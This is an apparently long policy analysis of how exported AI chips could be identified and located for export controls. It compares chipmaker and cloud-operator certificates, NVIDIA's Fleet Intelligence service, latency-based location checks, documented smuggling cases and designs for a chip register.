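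Caliptra may bring support to more chips. CHIPS Alliance says Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server products. OpenPRoT says its firmware implements the draft, with a six-step enrolment that starts from the manufacturer's certificate. Much of the project's documentation is unfinished, however. None of these documents names a GPU, TPU or other AI accelerator that an operator can enrol this way today.

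## The case for tracking chips by the chipmaker's certificate alone

Even under the Open Compute Project's draft, an operator has to check the chipmaker's certificate before it issues its own. The opposing view is that if a registry has to trust the chipmaker anyway, it could use the chipmaker's certificate alone and avoid dealing with everyone else's.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. Its parts appear in statements that standards bodies and companies made for other purposes, mostly about running data centres. It is still a strong argument, and NVIDIA already runs a service that works much as the argument recommends.

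### One key from the factory onwards

A registry for export controls needs an entry for each chip before the chip leaves the exporter. At that point, only the chipmaker has certified it. An operator's certificate comes later, if at all, because the chip must first reach an operator that wants to enrol it. If a distributor or reseller diverts the chip on the way, no operator ever receives it. The chipmaker's record would still show that the chip exists, and a registry that expected the chip to report in could notice that it hadn't.

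After that, the chipmaker's certificate stays the same whoever owns the chip. The table follows an imaginary GPU with Caliptra-style keys through several owners. One is a neocloud, a newer, smaller cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs.

| Event | Chipmaker's certificate | Operator certificates |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU leaves the factory | In place | None |
| A large operator buys it and enrols it | Unchanged | One, under the large operator's root |
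| A neocloud with no certificate authority buys it | Unchanged | The old one, which nobody maintains |
| Another operator buys it, fills more fuses and enrols it | Unchanged | A new one, for a new local key |
| A smuggler buys it | Unchanged | Whatever the smuggler leaves in place |

A smuggler has no reason to enrol a chip with an authority that regulators trust. Operator certificates will therefore tend to cover chips whose owners already cooperate, while the chips that regulators most want to find may have only the chipmaker's. (A smuggler also has no reason to let the chip answer an inspector, which is a problem whichever certificate the inspector asks for.)

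### What extra authorities would cost a registry

For each operator it relied on, a registry would have to accept another root certificate and find out how carefully that operator enrols chips. The formats also differ. Google uses signed manifests, Microsoft uses certificates, and AWS hasn't published a lasting identity for its Nitro cards. Caliptra's developers found that mixed root-of-trust designs made data centres harder to run, and a regulator handling a different scheme from each operator could have similar trouble.

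The registry would also have more records to reconcile. In a hypothetical example, a million chips might come from five designers, and each chip might pass through two of fifty operators during its life.

| | Chipmaker certificates only | Operator certificates as well |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificates to vet | 5 | 55 |
| Device certificates | 1 million | 3 million |
| Enrolment records linking them | None | 2 million |

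If one enrolment record in 200 were missing or wrong, the registry would have 10,000 mismatches to investigate even if no chips had been smuggled. The actual error rate may be higher, since the draft doesn't require operators to keep enrolment records.

A registry could use the chipmaker's certificate as the chip's main identity and treat an operator's certificate as supporting evidence. If an enrolment record were missing, the registry would lose some evidence but could still track the chip. The fragmentation argument is therefore much weaker against a registry that merely accepts operator certificates than against one that needs them to recognise chips.

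### How Fleet Intelligence checks a GPU

NVIDIA's service, Fleet Intelligence, mainly helps data centre staff keep track of their GPUs' temperature, power use and faults. NVIDIA offers it free to GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants. It also checks each GPU's identity and firmware:

1. The operator installs NVIDIA's agent, a small program, on each GPU server and enrols the server with the service.
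2. The agent asks the GPU for its measurements.
3. The GPU signs them, using certificates that lead back to NVIDIA's root.
4. The agent sends this evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the GPU's firmware.
5. The attestation service returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the operator sees the result in its inventory.

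The service repeats the check daily, or whenever the operator asks, and the operator can download a report of the results.

None of these steps requires the operator to have its own certificate authority or security chip, which is an advantage for tracking. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could afford to design Titan, Cerberus and Nitro, but a company that rents out a few thousand GPUs probably couldn't. With Fleet Intelligence, it can install a software package instead.

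The agent runs on the operator's own server, so a dishonest operator could install it on 900 servers and leave it off another 100, even though it can't forge a GPU's signature. Google's machine policies have the same weakness. But NVIDIA is better placed to notice missing GPUs, because it can compare the GPUs that report with those it certified and sold. It would still need to know which customer ended up with each GPU, which is harder when GPUs are sold through resellers.

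Attestation also doesn't cover every GPU that the service monitors. The service supports Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, but NVIDIA offers attestation only on the last two. For a Hopper GPU, such as an H100, the operator gets health readings and an inventory entry, but no signed proof of that entry.

### Estimating where a GPU is

The certificate check doesn't show where a GPU is. In its May 2026 post on the service, NVIDIA described location only in terms of "compute zones", groups of servers that the customer has enrolled at the same site. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that the service combines the agent's readings with communications latency and other measurements to estimate where the equipment is. That estimate would be more useful to a regulator than compute zones.

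Latency is the delay between sending a message and getting a reply. It can limit how far away a chip is because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

greatest distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a GPU a nonce and gets the signed reply 4 milliseconds later. The GPU is at most 400 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, though. Replies to other trusted servers would narrow the area further. (A careful checker would use 150 km per millisecond instead of 100, in case someone used a radio link, which is faster than fibre.)

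Slow networks and the time the GPU takes to sign can only make the GPU look further away than it is. An honest operator may fail a test when the network is congested, so the checker should repeat the test and use the fastest reply. A smuggler can add delay but can't shorten the time the signal needs to travel.

This protection works only if the checker times the GPU's own signature. If it times only the agent's replies and collects the GPU's signature separately, a smuggler could leave a server running the agent in Singapore and have it forward each signature request to a GPU in Shenzhen. The signature would be genuine, but the timing would show the server's location instead of the GPU's. Neither NVIDIA nor EconoTimes explains whether the GPU signs the replies that Fleet Intelligence times, which anyone planning to use its location estimates as evidence would need to know.

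The location test works the same way whether the chipmaker or a cloud operator certified the key that the GPU uses to sign the nonce. The practical advantage of the chipmaker's key is that it is already in the chip at export, so the test can begin with the first owner and continue after each sale.

### CSET's comparison of location methods

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways to check where exported AI chips are. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the study with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The study covered physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and the timing method, called ping-based location verification in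 the study.

Each method was judged on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

The authors then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each of the two methods that passed would cost and how many diverted chips it should detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the assumptions the authors varied. The result doesn't show that ping-based checks would catch most smuggling. Feldgoise said that these checks have serious limitations and that inspections would be a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

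Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports some of these limits at third hand, through a Tech Times article on CSET's work. Ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so they can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so any longer unexplained delay uses up the whole 20-mile margin.

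This may be good enough for export controls, because the main question is usually whether a chip is in China, not which building it is in. It is less adequate near a border. Only a narrow strait separates Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, and a licence for one does not cover the other.

CSET's results partly support the case for the chipmaker's certificate. A ping-based check needs a key inside the chip, because otherwise it locates whichever machine answers. But the certificate for that key could come from anyone the regulator trusts. Feldgoise and colleagues also found that inventory management tools weren't secure enough, and Fleet Intelligence is partly an inventory tool. Whether Fleet Intelligence would meet their four criteria depends on how closely its location estimate is tied to the GPU's signature.

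### The requirement for neoclouds

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service was optional at first. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region now had to register with the service to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it will require the service for all neoclouds based outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

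The requirement doesn't cover Google, Microsoft or Amazon, since they are neither neoclouds nor foreign. If it works as intended, NVIDIA's identity check will be compulsory for many smaller companies abroad and optional for the American companies that have their own security hardware. Chipmaker certificates might then be used to track chips at the neoclouds, and operator records to track those at the largest clouds. NVIDIA hasn't proposed this, and a registry of every chip would still need a way to combine the two.

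NVIDIA says the service already covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is a respectable start for a service introduced in 2025, but a small part of the total. AWS alone plans to deploy another two million NVIDIA GPUs over two years, and Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. NVIDIA's figure also doesn't separate GPUs that attest from Hopper GPUs that only report their health.

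Voltgrid News also notes that NVIDIA hasn't said when neoclouds must comply, which GPU generations the requirement covers, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether BIS will receive data outside audits. NVIDIA plans to keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are where they should be, which fits CSET's advice to use inspections alongside remote checks.

### The Chip Security Act

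The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location verification for advanced chips sold abroad. The text introduced in the House in May 2025 would bar the export of such a chip unless it has a "chip security mechanism" that can verify its location. It defined the term broadly, to include software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms. Licence holders would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or the wrong user.

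Under that definition, the law wouldn't specify who has to sign a chip's identity. Fleet Intelligence might qualify, and so might a system that used an operator's certificate. Feldgoise and colleagues similarly recommend that BIS at first allow any method that meets their four criteria. The timing still favours the chipmaker, because a mechanism that has to be in place before export can't depend on a foreign operator enrolling the chip later.

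A committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026, and Voltgrid News reported on 30 November that lawmakers were still weighing it. Congress could also act through the annual defence policy bill. IANS reported that the House minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said the same day that the defence bill should include restrictions to keep advanced American technology away from China. The reported remarks didn't mention the Chip Security Act or any method of verifying location.

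### NVIDIA would be checking its own product

If a regulator relied only on NVIDIA's certificates and Fleet Intelligence, one company would make the GPU, certify its key, publish the values that count as correct, run the service that determines whether the GPU passes, and sell GPUs to the customers it was checking. A strict check could reduce NVIDIA's sales. The company would also be embarrassed to discover that its own customers had diverted large numbers of chips.

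When NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, the chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA's chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

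A regulator could do some of the verification itself by obtaining NVIDIA's root certificate and reference values, sending its own nonces and checking the replies on its own computers, much as Intel's service can check an NVIDIA GPU locally. NVIDIA would then have no say in whether a particular GPU passed on a particular day.

But the regulator would still depend on NVIDIA to have certified the right keys. If a mistake or a bribed employee caused NVIDIA's factory system to certify a key that wasn't in any GPU, every later check against NVIDIA's root would accept that key. An operator that had received and installed each GPU would have separate evidence of how many there were. This is the best reason to want a second record, and Apple's two-vendor rule for its Google Cloud servers applies the same idea.

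Customs documents, delivery notes or an inspector's count could serve as the second record instead of a certificate, and could also expose a GPU that didn't exist. Supporters of the chipmaker-only view can accept all of these and still object to a second signing authority.

### Older chips would be left out

A system based on the chipmaker's certificate can only track chips that have one and can use it. Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer attestation for Hopper GPUs, and NVIDIA doesn't list the earlier Ampere generation as supported at all. The United States has restricted exports of the A100, an Ampere GPU, to China since 2022. Many of these older GPUs are still useful for AI, and some have already changed owners.

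The H100 that Gu and colleagues examined can already attest, so Hopper's silicon doesn't seem to be the obstacle. NVIDIA has announced no plan to add Hopper to Fleet Intelligence's attestation, but it may be able to do so later, although some servers might need new firmware or different settings.

Operator certificates wouldn't help with older chips either, since a GPU that can't attest with the chipmaker's certificate is unlikely to accept one from an operator. For an A100, an operator can offer an ordinary inventory record, perhaps signed by the server's Titan or Cerberus chip. That record is weaker evidence than a key in the GPU but better than nothing, and a rule that recognised only chipmaker certificates would exclude it.

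### Operators and foreign buyers would have to accept the service

A neocloud that joins Fleet Intelligence shares data with NVIDIA about its servers, GPUs and network, including how heavily the GPUs are used. An operator might not want its main supplier to know, just before they negotiate a new order, that half its GPUs are idle.

NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, and the agent can't change the server's settings. Customers can't similarly inspect the cloud service that receives the data. Operators outside the United States also worry that the US government might demand more from NVIDIA later.

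NVIDIA understands this worry and has campaigned against stronger controls. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Fleet Intelligence is neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, because a GPU that fails attestation keeps running and the operator can uninstall the agent. Still, compulsory monitoring software might not reassure a buyer who already suspected a hidden switch.

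Most neoclouds may accept tracking by the chipmaker because they need the GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new US rules "another hurdle" and worried about delays for honest customers that had already passed background checks. But he said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved.

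A treaty partner would be harder to persuade. China, for instance, would have little reason to trust an American company's server to verify chips in an American data centre. It might accept NVIDIA's certificates if it could check them itself, but it would probably want other evidence too.

### The chipmaker can't see who is using the chip

A GPU can stay in an approved data centre in Malaysia while a company in China uses it over the internet. It has the right key, firmware and location, so it passes every test that Fleet Intelligence is known to run. Voltgrid News points out that ping-based checks can't reveal who is renting it.

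The Commerce Department addressed this kind of use in a rule announced on 16 November 2026. An overseas data centre now needs a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. If these are the same points that US export rules use to rate individual chips, an H100 counts for a little under 16,000, and the limit is about 760 H100s. Martin adds that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal.

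Both accounts describe the rule in terms of licences, countries and total computing power. Neither mentions requiring operators to identify each chip, whether by serial number or certificate. An operator could perhaps comply by adding up the performance of the GPUs it rents to each customer, without telling anyone which GPUs they are.

That calculation needs the operator's records, because the operator, not the chipmaker, assigns GPUs to customers. NVIDIA has said it will apply the remote-access rules worldwide, and it seems to have started asking for the missing information. Faisal relays a report in The Information that neoclouds must now give NVIDIA a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates them any GPUs. NVIDIA declined to comment on the report. If the report is right, even the company best placed to track chips by its own certificates wants the operators'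 records, and it is getting them as unsigned lists.

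## Whether an operator's records cover the right chips for long enough

Operators know which customer is using a chip, which chipmakers usually don't. But an operator's records can help with tracking only if they cover the chips that go missing. Their usefulness depends on whether those chips were ever in a fleet where the operator assigns hardware identities, whether each identity belongs to the chip itself or only to the board beside it, and whether the record is still useful after the chip leaves the fleet.

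### How much AI computing is in these fleets

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A chip that does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as NVIDIA's H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) relays Epoch's figures of just under 3.5 million for Microsoft and about 2.5 million for Amazon. Together the three companies own about 11 million, or 55% of the total.

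Their operator identities probably cover less than that. AWS hasn't published a lasting identity for its Nitro cards, and without Amazon the share falls to just over 40%. Microsoft hasn't said how many of its AI servers have Cerberus or a successor. It also rents some computing from neoclouds and resells it to its customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. So an Azure customer may be using a GPU in a server that Microsoft doesn't own and didn't build.

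The documented smuggling is of NVIDIA's chips, so for export controls the relevant figure is the operators' share of those chips. Almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are TPUs, which don't count towards it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of NVIDIA's data centre sales, and Amazon and Google for about 9% each. Around 60% went to other buyers.

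A treaty that limited each party's total computing power would have to cover TPUs as well as GPUs, and the bulk of the chips would matter more than the few per cent that smugglers handle. The five largest American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Records from a handful of companies could therefore account for most of the computing power under such a treaty, even if they were no help in detecting smuggling.

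### Where the missing chips went

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock. The estimate is based partly on twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, which together involve about 157,000 chips.

Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the computing power on that list. The larger is the alleged Supermicro scheme, with about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors have charged individuals, not the company. One defendant, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in November, while Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs,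 but NVIDIA catalogued servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Smaller companies and individual brokers account for the rest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are not the alleged actors in any of the twelve cases.

C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found the same kinds of intermediary by reading contracts and trade data. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists purchases of at least 56 restricted chips by Chinese universities and research institutes in about six months, often through regional resellers with no established licence to sell NVIDIA products. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These numbers are small compared with Epoch's, but C4ADS counted only chips that the documents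 mention explicitly.

Some routes begin inside the United States or the supply chain. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News finding that some US-based companies with Chinese owners have leased or sold advanced chips on to companies in Southeast Asia. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August in connection with 130 servers containing NVIDIA's B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly entered China. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), the prosecutors called a senior manager at NVIDIA the "central figure". If that is right, a registry based on the chipmaker's sales records would have depended partly on someone accused of smuggling.

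So operator identities seem to be strongest where diversion is least documented. On this point, I put less weight on Epoch's ownership figures than on its list of cases, because those figures depend on assuming that conclusion.

Epoch assumes that none of the sales NVIDIA attributed to its largest customers were diverted to China. The list of cases doesn't depend on that assumption, but it includes only detected diversion, and Epoch's median guess is that about three-quarters of diversion goes undetected. Still, a company that rents out GPUs by the hour has a good commercial reason to notice when thousands are missing.

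Even a chip meant for Google has no operator identity while in transit. Location checks have a similar gap, because timing methods reveal little about chips in transit or storage, as Avellar and Grunewald note. A boxed chip also can't sign anything, regardless of who certified it. According to a report on Megaspeed, discussed in a letter that Senator Cotton's office published in October 2025, US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

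### What happens when staff replace parts

Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each. Each server's motherboard carries the operator's security chip, which identifies the machine, and the GPUs have keys certified by the chipmaker. In one year, staff replace 2% of the motherboards and 5% of the GPUs. These numbers are illustrative, and for simplicity, assume that no server has both its motherboard and a GPU replaced.

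Replacing 20 motherboards gives 20 servers new machine identities, even though the 160 GPUs in those servers haven't moved. Replacing 400 GPUs puts different chips in the servers but leaves every machine identity the same.

One register might count machine identities and multiply by eight. Another might have an entry for each GPU's own key, with dated links to the machines it has been in:

| | Register of machine identities | Register of chip keys with dated links |
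|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 identities, taken as 8,000 GPUs | 8,000 GPUs, all linked to a machine |
| After 20 motherboard replacements | 1,020 identities, taken as 8,160 GPUs | 8,000 GPUs, of which 160 have a new link |
| After 400 GPU replacements | No change | 8,400 GPUs, of which 400 have no current machine |

Whoever keeps the first register could delete the 20 old identities to bring the total back to 8,000. But this would be safe only if they knew that staff had scrapped the old motherboards and that nobody had shipped 20 complete servers abroad. The first register's failure to track the 400 GPUs is more serious, because its entries would be the same if the GPUs were in a storeroom or had been sent to Shenzhen. The second register lists the 400 keys that an inspector should ask about.

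Counting certificates instead of machines doesn't solve the problem. If the operator had also certified a second key in every GPU, a register that treated each certificate as a chip would initially list 16,000 GPUs.

Real replacement rates may be much lower than 5%. The American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier replaced about 0.45% of its GPUs a year, a rough figure from a small sample. At that rate, 36 of the 8,000 GPUs would be replaced each year. But among the two million NVIDIA GPUs that AWS plans to add, the same rate would mean 9,000 replacements a year, more chips than in nine of Epoch's twelve smuggling cases.

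A faulty GPU may be unable to sign a challenge, so the register has to record each GPU's key and machine while the GPU still works.

Of the three operators, Google has described the records closest to what the second register needs, because its machine policies name individual components. But each policy describes only the machine's current intended state, and when the intended hardware or software changes, Google Cloud generates a new policy and revokes the old one. To reconstruct a GPU's history, Google would have to keep the old policies and compare their hardware entries, since many changes would be only software updates. Microsoft would have to save the certificates that components present to Cerberus, and AWS hasn't published enough to show what it could supply.

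### Joining the records in one register

A middle position between using both kinds of certificate and using only the chipmaker's is that having many signing authorities does no harm as long as one register joins their records. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA could each keep their own root certificates and formats, and the register would match their records to each chip's permanent key.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank that works on AI policy, recommends something similar for location. It suggests combining timing checks with a centralised chip registry, so that regulators can better verify that chips aren't in restricted places. It estimates that a software-only timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The registry proposals described at the start add ownership, sales, border crossings and destruction. To join those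 records with the operators', a register would need at least these fields:

| Field | Who would supply it | Why the register needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent public key and chipmaker's certificate | Chipmaker | To recognise the chip |
| Model and printed serial number | Chipmaker | To rate the chip's performance, and to look it up when it has no power |
| Owner, with dates | Seller and buyer, separately | To follow sales |
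| Machine identity and slot, with start and end dates | Operator | To link the chip to a server |
| Signed evidence for each link | Operator | To show that the chip answered from that server |
| Any operator certificate, matched to the permanent key | Operator | To avoid counting the chip twice |
| Status, such as stored, faulty, destroyed or missing | Whoever holds the chip | To explain why it isn't answering |
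| Results of location tests, with dates | Whoever ran the test | To check the declared location |

The register could then apply some simple rules. A GPU can't be in two machines at once, so two current links for one key would mean that a record was out of date or that someone had copied the key. If a GPU had no current machine and no declared status for, say, 90 days, the register's administrators would ask its last owner about it.

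Keeping the links up to date needn't be much work. At the supercomputing centre's GPU replacement rate and the illustrative 2% for motherboards, the operator with 8,000 GPUs would report about 196 changed links a year, or fewer than four a week.

The fragmentation argument is weakest against a register like this, where entries come only from the chipmaker's records. An operator's mistake can link a chip to the wrong machine or to none, but it can't change how many chips are listed.

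The join also makes operators' records useful even if nobody smuggles chips out of a hyperscaler's data centre. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google confirmed which GPUs they had, inspectors could set aside nearly two-fifths of NVIDIA's recent data centre sales and look for the rest. Identifying GPUs by key would help in cases like Megaspeed's, where comparing the company's imports with NVIDIA's catalogue gives a gap of about 50,000 GPUs but doesn't show which GPUs make up the gap. A register of keys could list them, and inspectors could then recognise any that later answered a challenge elsewhere.

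Another use comes from the US rule announced in November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries took effect on 19 November, but it doesn't apply to chips going to companies headquartered in the United States if certain reporting requirements are met. Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must do the reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

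The exemption gives smugglers a reason to name an American company as the buyer. In the Supermicro case, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants prepared false documents naming a Southeast Asian company as the end user of servers they were sending to China. If an exporter reported shipping 800 GPUs to Microsoft in Malaysia, Microsoft's records could confirm that those 800 keys had arrived. This check wouldn't work for American buyers without such records, including most companies a smuggler would set up for the purpose.

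Someone would also have to run the register. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald favour methods in which private companies do much of the work. They suggest exporters or accredited outside auditors could carry out checks, although no system for accrediting auditors exists yet. If the exporter ran the register, NVIDIA would again be checking its own product. An auditor seems a better choice, if the operators would show it their records.

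### Retirement, resale and theft

If a large operator installs a GPU in 2027 and removes it in 2031, a good record shows which machine the GPU was in during those four years, when it last responded and what firmware it was running. After 2031 the operator has nothing new to record, though the GPU may still work.

Old chips are worth smuggling. C4ADS found that a Chinese state research institute bought four A100s about three years after the United States restricted them. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 procurement records and found that China's military kept acquiring A100s and H100s for years after the controls, through a network of 374 organisations that included shell companies.

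Diversion could shift to chips that hyperscalers have retired. Hyperscalers own more than half of the world's AI computing power, and all of their chips will eventually leave their data centres. If buyers diverted 3% of what Microsoft owned at the end of 2025, they would get about 105,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 111,000 that Epoch attributes to Megaspeed. No documented case involves retired Microsoft chips, but the company's records matter most when it retires chips, which is also when it has the least reason to maintain those records.

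If the operator sells the GPU, its record can show the date of sale and the buyer's name, which a regulator could use to start tracing the GPU. The chipmaker's certificate still identifies the GPU, but the regulator can't trace it past that first sale unless the buyer reports to the register. An operator certificate left on the GPU might wrongly suggest that the operator still has it. The operator should record an end date for its link to the GPU and tell the register that it no longer vouches for it.

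If the operator instead sells the complete server, the motherboard may go with the GPUs, and the old machine identity could remain valid outside the operator's data centers. A register of machine identities would not reflect the change, though adding an owner field would at least record the sale.

Destruction is harder to verify than sale. A destroyed GPU can't sign anything, so its failure to respond looks the same as that of a GPU hidden in a warehouse. Whoever runs the register would have to rely on a witness, a photograph or the remains. They should also keep the entry permanently, because a GPU recorded as destroyed in 2031 might answer a challenge in 2033. Its signature would show that the record was false or that someone had extracted the key.

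When a thief takes a GPU from a rack, an operator that checks individual components can tell that the theft happened between the last check that passed and the first that failed. It can also give the police the GPU's key. An operator that checks only component types would notice an empty slot, but it wouldn't notice if an insider swapped in a worn-out GPU of the same model. Neither kind of record shows where the stolen GPU went. If the operator's own managers sold the GPU and recorded it as faulty, the register would still list it as faulty until its key turned up somewhere else.

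## Whether outsiders can check an operator's identities

A register that copies an operator's records will repeat any lies in them until somebody outside the company checks. To do that, an outsider needs a genuine copy of the root key, an identifier that points to particular hardware, something to query, and the consent of whoever controls the server. The four systems differ a good deal on all of these:

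| System | Public root key | What a reply identifies | Where the query goes | Whose consent it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | None in Google's documentation | A security chip, to Google's own systems | Google's internal services | Google's |
| Cerberus | None in Azure's documentation | A security chip, to Microsoft's own systems | Microsoft's Host Attestation Service | Microsoft's |
| Nitro | Yes, for attestation documents | An instance and its software | The instance | The customer renting the instance |
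| NVIDIA's attestation | Yes | One GPU | The GPU, with NVIDIA, Intel or the verifier's own software checking the reply | Whoever controls the server |

An open design doesn't seem to make an identity easier to check. Cerberus has an open design, but outsiders can do more with the certificate in an NVIDIA GPU, whose design is mostly secret.

In every row, an insider has to allow the query. A regulator might get the legal power to require this. A rival could only rent a machine like any other customer and check that machine. A regulator could also do this, without announcing itself, and record the identifiers of whichever NVIDIA GPUs it got. That would be a cheap spot check on an operator's records, provided the operator passed on the GPUs' evidence, but it would not cover GPUs that the operator keeps for its own use.

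Google's own systems check the attestation in Private AI Compute, its service for private data from phones. Google has said it plans to let outside experts inspect the evidence and confirm that it includes only software Google has endorsed. The experts would then learn what software was running, but not necessarily which TPUs it was running on.

### Marking its own work

Google, Microsoft and Amazon each design the security hardware, run the authority that signs for it, keep the inventory and decide what counts as passing. Any of the three could hide accelerators by leaving them out of the inventory, a weakness Google's machine policies also have.

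Internal controls don't help much with this, because they guard against employees, not the company. NCC Group, which reviewed Private AI Compute for Google in 2025, explained how Google as a whole could defeat its own protections by having Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to a modified server. NCC Group knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out, and thought some of this power was unavoidable.

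The Trusted Computing Group similarly acknowledges that a customer who checks a machine's serial number relies on the operator to report accurately which machine should be doing the work. It also warns that an unexplained software hash means little if a government has forced the operator to install a compromised version. A treaty partner would worry about this kind of case, in which a government and its companies act together.

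Operators can reasonably reply that they have the chips. A chipmaker knows what it sold, but the operator keeps the hardware in a locked building with guards and cameras. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes professional security staff at the perimeter and building entrances. Authorised employees must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the data centre floor, and AWS logs and routinely audits their access. Accreditation bodies also audit AWS's environments, and AWS has written its restrictions on staff access into its service terms, which Wilson stresses are legally binding.

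Custody is good evidence, and a chipmaker has no comparable evidence once a chip has left its possession. But most of these controls protect customers' data. AWS's strictest custody rule keeps storage devices that held customer data under its control until it has securely decommissioned them. Google Cloud likewise mentions metal detectors that can catch people taking storage media out of its data centres. Neither company describes an equivalent rule for accelerators, although the price of accelerators must give both a strong reason to keep track of them. The contract terms Wilson cites also cover access to customers' data and don't guarantee anybody an accurate count of GPUs.

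### What NCC Group examined at AWS

The best-known outside check on Nitro is a review that AWS commissioned from NCC Group in late 2022. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of the resulting report, set out seven claims about the servers:

1. No employee of the cloud provider can log in to the underlying server.
2. No administrative interface can reach customers' content there.
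3. No employee can read customers' content on the server's own storage or on encrypted volumes.
4. No employee can read encrypted data crossing the network.
5. Every use of an administrative interface requires authentication and authorization.
6. AWS logs every such use.
7. Servers run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supported all seven. They relied mainly on interviews with AWS's engineers, including the lead engineer, and on design documents. AWS kept its internal documents on one of its own systems, where the reviewers could read them without taking copies. The reviewers did no hands-on testing and did not examine in detail how AWS had built any component. NCC Group therefore couldn't vouch that what AWS had told it was accurate or that the real system matched the design.

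The scope also excluded the Nitro cards, their firmware, the hypervisor, the wider EC2 control plane, and the physical site and its security controls. So the review didn't test the hardware that would hold a lasting identity, or the guards and locked doors that custody depends on.

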